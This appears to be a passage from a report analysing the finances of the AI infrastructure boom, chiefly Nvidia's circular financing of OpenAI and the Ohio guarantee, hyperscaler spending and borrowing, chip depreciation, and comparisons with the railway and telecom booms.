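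Nvidia was more cautious in its filings. In November 2025 it told shareholders that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement (Newsio, *Nvidia says there's 'no assurance' of final agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that the deal was still unsigned. The announcement had helped to drive up AI shares two months earlier (Roytburg, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*, 2025). At the end of January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the $100 billion had never been a commitment. In February Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI as one of several investors in a larger funding round.

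The next plan was a guarantee instead of an investment. In late July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described talks for Nvidia to guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that the talks also covered $350 billion of financing for chips. By 14 August, Nvidia had cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, covering half the site, because investors worried about the risk, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. Three days later, it signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion.

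| Date | What Nvidia would provide | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Letter of intent, never signed in that form |
| February 2026 | Investment in OpenAI | $30 billion | Agreed |
| July 2026 | Guarantee for the Ohio site | About $250 billion | Talks |
| July 2026 | Financing for chips | About $350 billion | Talks |
| August 2026 | Guarantee for half of the Ohio site | At most $105 billion | Contract |

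The announcements total more than $800 billion, but the agreed sums come to $135 billion. Nvidia will pay most of that $135 billion only if OpenAI defaults.

OpenAI's other big deals from that autumn were structured differently. It agreed to rent computing power from Oracle under a contract that the Wall Street Journal put at $300 billion over about five years. This deal is not circular on its own, because Oracle is not paying OpenAI to buy anything. It becomes part of a longer loop when Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia.

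AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips, in effect offered OpenAI a discount paid in shares. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD systems. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as its purchases and AMD's share price reach set targets. The last share-price target is $600, at which the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The discount therefore grows with investors' enthusiasm for AMD, which the deal encouraged.

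### What Nvidia promised in Ohio

The Ohio data centre will stand on a former uranium-enrichment site called PORTS-Pike. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own it, and OpenAI will rent 8 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) promised to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and to provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's systems. OpenAI already owned shares in SB Energy, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026).

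*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains when Nvidia has to pay. OpenAI must first default on a lease or become insolvent. SB Energy then has to look for another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, try to sell the building. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall. For example, if the guaranteed amount for one building is $10 billion and SB Energy can sell the building for only $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion and OpenAI owes Nvidia that amount. Nvidia will find this debt hard to collect, because it arises only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent.

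Dina concludes that Nvidia is backing the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. In its quarterly report of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) described its obligations as "defined portions of lease and power payments". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because either way Nvidia loses money if OpenAI fails when few other companies want a data centre of that size.

The $105 billion is also a maximum. The site has nine phases, and the guarantee for each generally starts with its lease. The first lease starts in Nvidia's financial year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and ends if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. If OpenAI collapsed in 2027, before any lease had begun, Nvidia would probably owe nothing under these terms, though it would lose much of its $30 billion investment.

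In exchange, Nvidia could receive $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of systems at the site, DataCenterNews reports. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, that is $112 billion to $150 billion before other costs, so one full generation of sales would cover the worst case. The guarantee does not pay for the chips. In August Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with several large capital providers, who might raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia warned in the quarterly report that these memorandums might not lead to contracts either.

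### How $10 billion goes out and comes back

In a simple example, a chip supplier buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, which spends all of the money on chips that cost the supplier $3 billion to make. The table shows how such a deal affects the supplier's accounts, with running totals in billions of dollars. It leaves out tax and other costs.

| | Revenue | Profit | Cash | Value of the shares |
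|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the investment | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| After the customer buys the chips | 10 | 7 | −3 | 10 |
| Later, if the customer fails | 10 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Later, if the shares double | 10 | 17 | −3 | 20 |

After the sale, the supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, although it has $3 billion less cash than when it started. Its cash flow from operations also looks healthy, at $7 billion, because accountants record the share purchase separately as an investment. A reader can see the loop only by comparing the operating and investing sections of the cash-flow statement.

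If the customer fails, the supplier writes off the shares and ends up losing the $3 billion it spent making the chips. The loss appears in a later year, and the original sale remains in the revenue figures. If the customer finds paying users, the shares gain value and the users start to fund the next order. Another $5 billion of chips, made for $1.5 billion, would earn a profit of $3.5 billion and leave the supplier with more cash than it began with.

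The supplier breaks even if the shares keep 30% of their value, while an ordinary investor who paid the same price needs them to keep all of it. A supplier with spare chips and wide margins can therefore afford to back a customer that other investors would reject, so its investment is weaker evidence of the customer's prospects than the same investment by a pension fund.

This calculation changes when chips are scarce. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, a supplier that instead finances a customer who fails is $10 billion worse off. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August. A company that can sell almost everything it makes has little reason to create artificial demand for this quarter's products, though it may still want to lock in customers for later ones.

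Nvidia's cash-flow statement allows a rough estimate of how much revenue its own investments could explain. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. If all of that money had immediately come back as chip purchases, it would account for 24% of Nvidia's $177.8 billion in revenue, compared with 1.4% in the same months of 2025. Revenue grew by $87 billion between the two periods while spending on shares grew by $41 billion, so at least $46 billion of the growth must have had another source.

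The 24% is too high in one way, since some of these companies buy few or no chips, but it leaves out guarantees and the money that customers raise from others because Nvidia has backed them. Nvidia also recorded $23.7 billion of mostly unrealised gains on its shareholdings in those six months, which made up 17% of its pre-tax profit.

### How much AI investment is circular

The best industry-wide data come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, BIS Bulletin No 137) draws on a sample of 1,246 AI firms, from chip makers to app developers. It matches the firms' investment deals with records of who supplies whom, and finds 972 relationships between 2021 and 2025 in which one AI firm invested in another.

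Frost and colleagues call such a relationship circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any time in those five years. It can take three forms:

- The investor supplies the company it invests in, as when a chip maker buys shares in an AI developer that uses its chips. This was the most common form, at 64%.
- The investor buys from the company it invests in. OpenAI's stake in its landlord, SB Energy, fits this description.
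- Each sells to the other. Nvidia owns shares in the cloud company CoreWeave, sells it chips and rents computing power from it.

The headline percentages are easy to misquote because each is a share of something different.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7% | The value of all deals in which AI firms invested | Deals whose target was another AI firm |
| 55.2% | The value of all deals in which AI firms received investment | Deals with another AI firm among the investors |
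| 16.1% | The number of AI-to-AI deals | Deals between firms that also traded with each other |
| 46.4% | The value of AI-to-AI deals | Deals between firms that also traded with each other |

Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that about 26% of the money AI firms raised came through deals that included a trading partner, so it would be wrong to report that 46.4% of investment in AI is circular. The last two rows of the table also show that circular deals were, on average, about four and a half times as large as other AI-to-AI deals.

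Even 26% is probably too high, because Frost and colleagues could not see how much each investor contributed, so they had to count the full value of every deal. If an AI developer raises $40 billion, with $2 billion from its chip supplier and $38 billion from pension funds, all $40 billion counts as AI-to-AI investment and as circular, although only 5% came from a supplier. The largest funding rounds tend to have many investors, and they dominate any total by value. The bulletin's claim that 55.2% of incoming investment "came from other AI firms" is therefore stronger than the data support. The definition of circular investment is also broad, since a single trading relationship at any point in five years is enough to qualify.

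Other features of the data point the opposite way. The data stop at the end of 2025, before the Ohio guarantee, and they include investments but not guarantees or promises to rent. They also cover companies in pairs, so they can miss loops that pass through a third company, such as the one through Oracle.

### Why a supplier might finance its customers

Economists have long had respectable explanations for vendor financing. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing, which banks find hard to learn. If Nvidia knows that a cloud company runs its chips day and night, it can safely lend to that company when a bank would hesitate. But while Nvidia can infer from heavy use that people want the computing power at today's price, it can't infer whether they will keep paying once investors stop subsidising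 it.

Nvidia gives a related reason in its quarterly report. It believes AI developers and smaller cloud companies have plenty of demand but lack the credit ratings they need for long leases and large loans. The biggest cloud providers can arrange these themselves, and Nvidia expects them to keep doing so. A guarantee in effect lets a tenant that doesn't yet have a strong credit rating rely on Nvidia's. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia compares reserving land, power and buildings to the way it already reserves memory and chip-making capacity.

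Such deals also help keep competitors out. With a few exceptions, OpenAI cannot install chips from AMD or anyone else besides Nvidia at the Ohio site. In a similar arrangement in November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an analyst's note from the time of the July talks, predicted that the guarantees would let Nvidia sell more equipment and rated its shares undervalued.

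Nvidia is also acting as though it believes the demand is real. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $390 billion in October. A company that only wanted to inflate its quarterly sales would not order parts years ahead. Nvidia could still be wrong about demand, in which case these orders will add to its losses.

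### How one failure could spread

The main argument against circular deals is that they make companies fail together. A bank that lends to a bakery, a garage and a dentist can expect most of them to survive if one does badly, but nearly all of Nvidia's exposures depend on demand for AI. If that demand fell sharply, Nvidia would lose sales, the shares it holds would drop in value, and tenants it had guaranteed might default, all within a year or so. It would also have to look for new tenants while the market was weak.

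Under a newer kind of contract, Nvidia also sells chips to some cloud companies and promises to rent whatever capacity they cannot sell to others, usually for six years. These promises totaled $36 billion in July 2026. They cost Nvidia nothing while demand is strong, and it may receive a share of the cloud companies' revenue. If demand weakens, Nvidia has to rent the unsold capacity and becomes these companies' main customer. The company warns shareholders that it might not be able to use or resell all the capacity. These sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales in which the buyer takes all the risk.

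Outsiders cannot easily add up these risks. Nvidia discloses the Ohio guarantee in the notes to its accounts but does not count it among its $91 billion of liabilities. The State of AI observes that Huang's long post on the day of the deal did not mention the $105 billion, which appeared in a filing the same day. Investors could look up that figure because Nvidia is a listed company, but OpenAI is private and does not have to publish the same detail. Nvidia discloses that a meaningful part of its own revenue came from "one AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses for itself, renting from Nvidia's cloud customers, but it gives no figure.

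Huang answered the charge of circular financing by saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," which is what the contract requires. OpenAI says it sized the lease to its projected long-term needs, so paying the rent depends on customers it mostly does not have yet. Until it has them, investors will have to provide part of the money, and Nvidia is one of the largest.

### Lucent and Nortel

Critics of these deals often bring up Lucent and Nortel, which made equipment for telephone and data networks. Around 2000 both lent heavily to their customers. By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many of the borrowers were young telecom companies that banks would not fund on the same terms. When investors stopped funding these companies in 2000 and 2001, the companies stopped ordering equipment and could not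 repay their loans, so Lucent lost sales and loan repayments at the same time.

Lucent's lending to one of them, Winstar, shows how far credit can distort sales. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend the company up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused it more money, and in 2009 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make it buy equipment it did not yet need. Nortel, a Canadian company, lent its customers less than Lucent did but suffered the same collapse in orders. It went bankrupt in 2009 after an accounting scandal and years of losses, so its loans were only one of several causes.

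Relative to sales, Nvidia's guarantees are about as large as Lucent's promises were. Nvidia's revenue for the financial year ending in January 2027 should be about $424 billion, if the last quarter matches its forecast of $130 billion. Its guarantees, a maximum of $108.5 billion including $3.5 billion for smaller cloud companies, are 26% of that. Adding the $99 billion of shares it owned in July, the $25 billion it had promised to invest and the $36 billion of cloud contracts brings the total to 63%, though some of those shares are in companies that are not customers.

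Nvidia can bear losses far better than Lucent could. Lucent generated very little cash from its operations in those years. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in one quarter, and at that rate about four months of profit would cover the Ohio guarantee. But a slump that triggered the guarantee would also shrink Nvidia's profit, so covering it would take longer.

Nvidia's customers are also stronger. Of the $107.6 billion that its data-centre business took in last quarter, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Most of these are very profitable, though they too have begun borrowing for data centres. Nvidia also provides much of its support by buying shares in customers, who owe no interest on that money and cannot default on it. This makes it easier for a struggling customer to cut back and carry on, when debt might have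 forced it to close. The drawback for Nvidia is that shareholders are paid last when a company fails.

The parallel with Lucent is therefore closer for Nvidia's smaller customers than for Nvidia itself. Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses grew 195% over the year to $47.5 billion, much faster than sales to hyperscalers. This group includes the companies that rely most on Nvidia's credit, and Lucent's experience suggests they would be the first to stop buying.

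### What circular deals can reveal about demand

Nvidia's revenue from a buyer it has helped to fund is poor evidence of final demand for AI, but this circular financing does not show that the demand is missing. Suppose two AI companies each receive $10 billion from a supplier and spend it all on that supplier's chips. The supplier's accounts for that year would look the same even if one company had 100 million paying subscribers and the other had none.

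Circular financing has little bearing on how capable AI becomes, because a chip trains a model equally well whoever paid for it. But it does affect how long the growth can last. Suppliers' money could push spending above what users' payments would support. 80,000 Hours expects investment to hit limits around 2030, and the extra spending would make any slowdown then more abrupt.

The decisive figure is revenue from people and firms outside the loop, who pay for AI out of their own income. This includes a household's subscription or a bank's spending on programming tools, but not a start-up's use of Nvidia's money to buy access to OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI records the start-up as an ordinary customer. No company publishes this breakdown.

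The available figures allow only a rough comparison. Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. At October's pace, Nvidia's data-centre customers are paying it $430 billion a year, more than four times that revenue, before they pay for buildings, electricity or staff. This gap does not prove there is a bubble, because hyperscalers also use the chips in their own products, the chips last for several years, and AI companies' revenue has been growing much faster than Nvidia's. But *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress, now interim chief executive, expects Nvidia's revenue to rise 75% in the next financial year. That would take it to about $740 billion.

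If outside revenue catches up, customers will need less of Nvidia's help. The Ohio contract allows for this by ending the guarantee once OpenAI has a satisfactory credit rating. To get that rating, OpenAI will have to convince people other than its chip suppliers that revenue from its users can cover the rent.

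## The data-centre boom beside the railway and telecom booms

Until 2026 the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Their spending has now outgrown that cash, and they rely increasingly on lenders and outside investors. British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecom companies in the 1990s also raised huge sums to build networks ahead of demand. The networks proved useful, but many of their investors lost most of their money.

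### What the hyperscalers are spending

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) tracks the companies' forecasts of their own capex for 2026, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Company | January forecast | April forecast | July forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 190 | 175 |

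The July figures add up to $720–745 billion. FactSet (2026) puts the year's total for five companies close to $800 billion, including equipment leases and customers' advance payments. Part of the increase comes from more expensive components, especially memory chips, so some of the extra money buys no extra computing power. Wall Street analysts were as surprised as the forecasters of AI capability. Their average forecast for the year's AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web.

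A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in after running costs. Subtracting capex gives its free cash flow. Epoch AI found that since early 2023 the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capex goes from half of operating cash flow to all of it in a little over two years. Epoch expected the lines to cross around the third quarter of 2026. They crossed in the second, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), which adds that the companies remain extraordinarily profitable. (A company can report large profits while its cash runs down, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years.)

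Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March, but it spent all but $1.2 billion of that on capex. By July its free cash flow over twelve months was negative, and so was Google's for the quarter. On Epoch's trends, Microsoft's capex would not exceed its operating cash flow until 2028. The Financial Times' *Big Tech's $725bn AI spending spree* reported forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would have a combined free cash flow of about $4 billion in the third quarter. Their combined average since the pandemic was $45 billion a quarter.

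### From cash to debt

The hyperscalers used to carry much less debt than other companies. In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) describe how AI companies are turning to bonds, leases and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Private credit funds have lent more than $200 billion to AI-related firms, nearly 8% of all their loans, and Aldasoro and colleagues project that this will reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

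These funds charge AI firms almost the same interest margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Yet share prices imply that AI companies will earn extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the returns. Good collateral could justify an ordinary interest rate on a loan to a risky business, but fewer than half of these loans have any.

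Some of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) examines the best-known example, Meta's Hyperion data centre. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, around 90% of the project's cost. Meta will rent the site on five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. If it leaves early, the owners will sell what it gives up, and Meta will pay the difference if the sale raises less than a guaranteed price. Nvidia has made a similar promise in Ohio.

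Meta will certainly owe either the rent or the guarantee, but American accounting rules do not yet require it to record either as a debt. The joint venture pays an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid in its own name, which adds more than $5 billion over the bond's life. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it like a software company, and heavy debts could make them value it like a utility.

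The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such deals "shadow borrowing". The ratings agency Moody's counted $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, $660 billion of which was not on their balance sheets. In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reported that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet deals were paying for a rising share of the boom.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) suggests that the companies keep spending because each may believe that only a few firms will dominate the market, and would rather overspend than drop out. In the report's model of such a race, every increase in capital spending reduces the industry's total gain, which can turn negative if AI disappoints.

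### What a data centre adds to GDP

A new data centre counts towards GDP as investment, but statisticians subtract any imported equipment because it was made abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a large 200-megawatt AI data centre costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power connections. If an American company imports all the computing equipment, investment rises by $8.2 billion and imports by $5.6 billion, so GDP rises by only $2.6 billion.

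Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, subtracted imports from investment in computers and software for the first three quarters of 2025. Before the subtraction, this investment appeared to add more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter. After it, the contribution was 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third, or about a fifth of all growth over the nine months. Headlines at the time attributed far more of the growth to AI. The Harvard economist Jason Furman had calculated, without subtracting imports, that equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. The estimates that subtract imports may be slightly too low, because part of the price of an imported Nvidia server pays for design work in the United States, and official statistics may miss some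 of that income.

Capex adds to economic growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If the hyperscalers spent $750 billion every year, their capex would stop adding to growth after the first year, and a cut to $500 billion would subtract from it. Because the United States imports chips and servers, much of that loss would fall on the countries that make them, including Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam.

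### The revenue needed to pay it back

Suppose companies spend $750 billion, two-thirds of it on chips and other equipment and one-third on buildings and power, roughly as in Van Nieuwerburgh's example. An asset that costs K and lasts n years earns a yearly return of r if each year it brings in

K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

To earn a 10% return, $500 billion of equipment that lasts three years has to bring in $201 billion a year, and $250 billion of buildings that last 20 years, $29 billion. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs add about $32 billion, if they are the same share of the total as in Carpinelli and colleagues' estimates. The companies therefore need $262 billion a year. The table shows how this total changes with the life of the chips and the return that investors want.

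| Life of the chips | Yearly revenue with no return | Yearly revenue for a 10% return | Yearly revenue for a 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $211 billion | $262 billion | $291 billion |
| 4 years | $169 billion | $219 billion | $247 billion |
| 6 years | $128 billion | $176 billion | $204 billion |

The revenue needed depends more on how long the chips last than on the target return. Halving the chips' life from six years to three adds $86 billion a year to the revenue needed for a 10% return, while raising the return to 15% adds less than $30 billion. These figures cover only one year's capital spending. After three years of spending at this rate, the companies would need $528 billion a year in revenue with six-year chips or $786 billion with three-year ones.

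OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $350 billion from their cloud businesses in the year to September 2025, but probably more than half of that came from ordinary services such as web hosting. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of their revenue to cloud companies to rent computing power.

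Carpinelli and colleagues are much more optimistic. They say a rack of 72 Nvidia chips pays for itself in about a year. A rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025 cloud companies were advertising such racks for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices a rack pays for itself in five to nine months, and the longer estimate allows for idle time, discounts and overheads.

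The hyperscalers' cash flow does not show returns like that. FactSet's figures imply that five of them spent about $380 billion in their 2025 financial years. If the money had come back within a year, their annual operating cash flow should have risen by about that much. It rose by 23%, or roughly $130 billion, which suggests a payback of nearly three years even if AI brought in the whole increase. Some of those data centres had not yet opened, and companies used others to train their own models, so the eventual payback could be quicker. But few large customers pay the advertised price, and some who do are spending investors' money.

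### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company counts against each year's profit. For $500 billion of equipment, the yearly charge is $167 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $83 billion if it lasts six. A company that assumes six years therefore reports higher profits at first and lower profits later than one that assumes three. The assumption does not change its free cash flow, because the company has already paid for the equipment.

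Most hyperscalers assume their servers will last five or six years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused them of overstating their profits. Nvidia releases better chips every year or two, and Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years.

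Burry's critics reply that an owner can move an old chip to easier work, and Nvidia says that chips it sold in 2020 were still fully in use in 2025. But computing power was scarce for much of that time, so this does not show what old chips would earn in a glut.

How long a chip runs also matters less than how much it earns. Suppose chips last six years, but competition from newer ones cuts the rent they earn by 30% a year. To earn a 10% annual return, $500 billion of equipment would have to bring in $214 billion in its first year, more than the $201 billion a year it would need if it lasted only three years at a steady rent. So Nvidia can be right about how long chips work and Burry about how quickly they lose value.

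Carpinelli and colleagues think critics exaggerate the danger to profits, since chips that pay for themselves in a year are a safe investment even if they last only three. They take the effect on cash more seriously, because a company that has to replace its equipment every few years has less left for shareholders, however fast it grows. PwC expects data-centre spending to recur every four to six years, whereas spending on earlier networks declined once companies had built them.

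### The railway mania

In the mid-1840s the British Parliament approved thousands of miles of new railway. Investors could buy shares with a small deposit, and the companies demanded the rest as they built. Spending on railways peaked at about 7% of GDP in 1847. Share prices were already falling by then, and they dropped by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Companies never built about a third of the approved lines.

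The network still grew from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000 in six years, and passenger journeys rose from roughly 70 million in 1850 to more than 300 million in 1870. Much of that network is still in use, and passengers gained far more from it than the investors who had bought shares at their peak.

### The telecom boom

American telecom companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or about 1.2% of GDP. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost thirteenfold a year. Traffic was growing exponentially, but it was doubling only about once a year. In 2002 the industry was using less than 3% of its fibre, and telecom shares had lost around $2 trillion in value.

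Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $22.4 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, valuing the whole company at about $400 million. In 2011 another telecom company, Level 3, bought it for about $3 billion, including its debts. The cables proved valuable, but those who bought after the crash made the gain.

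During the telecom boom, companies built for traffic that had not arrived, whereas Carpinelli and colleagues report that new AI data centres are close to full. This is an important difference between the two booms, but investors' subsidies account for some of the data centres' use.

### How large the AI boom is by comparison

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates what several American booms cost relative to GDP. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a figure for AI in the first quarter of 2026.

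| Boom | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7%, at the peak |
| American railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% a year on average |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecom and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 0.8% |
| AI infrastructure, 2025–2032 | 2.8%, if companies build everything they have planned |

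The last row is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that companies add 200 gigawatts of data centres, four times what the United States has now. The 0.8% figure is low partly because it leaves out what American companies build abroad. The hyperscalers' worldwide capital spending for all purposes in 2026 equals about 2.3% of American GDP.

Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) said the BIS annual report showed that the AI boom had dwarfed the railway and internet booms. But the BIS chart measures how many times investment has multiplied since each boom began, and AI investment started from a low base. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, relative to the economy, AI investment in mid-2025 was about half as large as the rise in technology spending during the dot-com boom.

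A small boom can still do damage. Aldasoro and colleagues compared six earlier investment booms and found that in the year after a boom ended, growth averaged more than one percentage point below its boom-time rate. The biggest drop followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. The BIS annual report adds that the canal, railway, 1920s and dot-com booms all ended in recessions. That list consists of famous crashes, so it can't show how often investment booms end badly. Drawing a stronger conclusion from similar examples, the investor Paul Kedrosky told The Ringer (2026) that it would be a first in economic history if AI did not bring a bubble.

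These comparisons also suggest a limit on how long AI investment can keep growing at its recent pace. If the hyperscalers' capex grew 70% a year from $750 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.3 trillion in 2030, or about 16% of American GDP, more than twice the share Britain spent on railways in 1847. Growth in capex therefore has to slow well before then, which supports 80,000 Hours' expectation that investment will hit limits around 2030. It may slow as soon as 2027, for which Platformonomics considers $1 trillion plausible, an increase of only about a third.

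### Perez's theory, and where chips differ from track

The economist Carlota Perez has the best-known explanation of how a bubble can leave something useful behind. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Perez divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the installation period, financiers pour money into a new technology until share prices rise far above what earnings justify and the market crashes. In the deployment period that follows, ordinary businesses use the technology across the economy. The frenzy funds infrastructure that cautious investors would not have paid for, and the crash lets the next owners buy it cheaply. Global Crossing fits this pattern well.

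AI fits this pattern less well because chips age much faster than track or fibre. Fibre laid in the 1990s was still useful when YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and engineers could multiply a cable's capacity by changing the equipment at each end. A chip bought in 2026 and left idle for five years would lose most of its value. After an AI crash, universities and start-ups could rent computing power cheaply, but only for a few years.

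The buildings and power connections, about a third of the cost, would last much longer, though they can also go out of date. A rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips uses 80 to 120 and often needs liquid cooling, so many older data centres are unsuitable for AI. The next generation of chips could make today's buildings unsuitable too. Grid connections and substations are the safest part of the investment, since almost any industry can use them. Research would also survive a crash, because published methods and downloadable models keep working even if the companies that paid for them fail.

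Perez has also argued that AI is a later stage of the computer revolution, whose frenzy ended in 2000, rather than a new revolution. On that view, her theory does not predict a second crash followed by a golden age, so people who use it to reassure AI investors go further than she does.

### The record of bubble warnings

Jim Covello, head of equity research at Goldman Sachs, gave the best-known early warning in June 2024. He doubted that AI could solve problems valuable enough to justify about $1 trillion of planned spending, and thought investors might lose interest if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months. But he advised clients to keep their shares in the companies supplying the equipment, because bubbles can take a long time to burst.

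That advice was good, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue has almost quadrupled from the $30 billion it earned then. Covello's doubts about usefulness now look wrong in programming, where AI companies have found many paying customers. They have held up better elsewhere, since most companies that use AI still report no effect on their profits.

Jared Bernstein and the economist Ryan Cummings argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that AI companies were spending far more than they could plausibly earn back. Cummings told Tech Policy Press that a bubble was much more likely than not. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since doubled from $57 billion. Anyone who expected the spending to stop was wrong, but this growth doesn't refute Bernstein and Cummings's argument, because Nvidia's sales are its customers' costs. The hyperscalers' results are a better test, and they are mixed. Operating cash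 flow has grown quickly, but free cash flow has almost disappeared.

Investors have become more nervous. Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, noted in early November that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. A 27% fall cancels only a 37% rise, so it does not by itself show that people who called a bubble long before the peak were right.

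A few days later Krugman discussed the question with Bernstein and Furman, and in the transcript all three are less certain than their reputations suggest (Krugman 2026, *bubbel trubbel*). Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble", citing more than $1 trillion of capital spending, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). He also expects AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally. His main new worry was debt, which had played little part when he and Cummings first wrote. Krugman pointed out that the big spenders of the dot-com era captured few of the gains from the internet. But he saw no sign of the popular investing craze he remembered from the 1990s, and most of today's spenders are established companies.

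Furman said his view on whether AI is a bubble changed from day to day. His case for a bubble is that AI companies can't easily hold on to their customers. People can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes, and as models improve, older and cheaper ones become good enough for most purposes. If so, prices will fall and users will get most of the benefit.

One of Furman's reasons for doubt is his own record. In April 2017 he called Tesla a bubble because it had become more valuable than Ford or General Motors while making fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Its shares have since risen about 2,000%, and would have to fall by 95% to return to the price he thought absurd. A critic who calls a bubble without giving a date can wait indefinitely for a crash, but the call is of no use to investors if prices never fall back to where they were when he made it.

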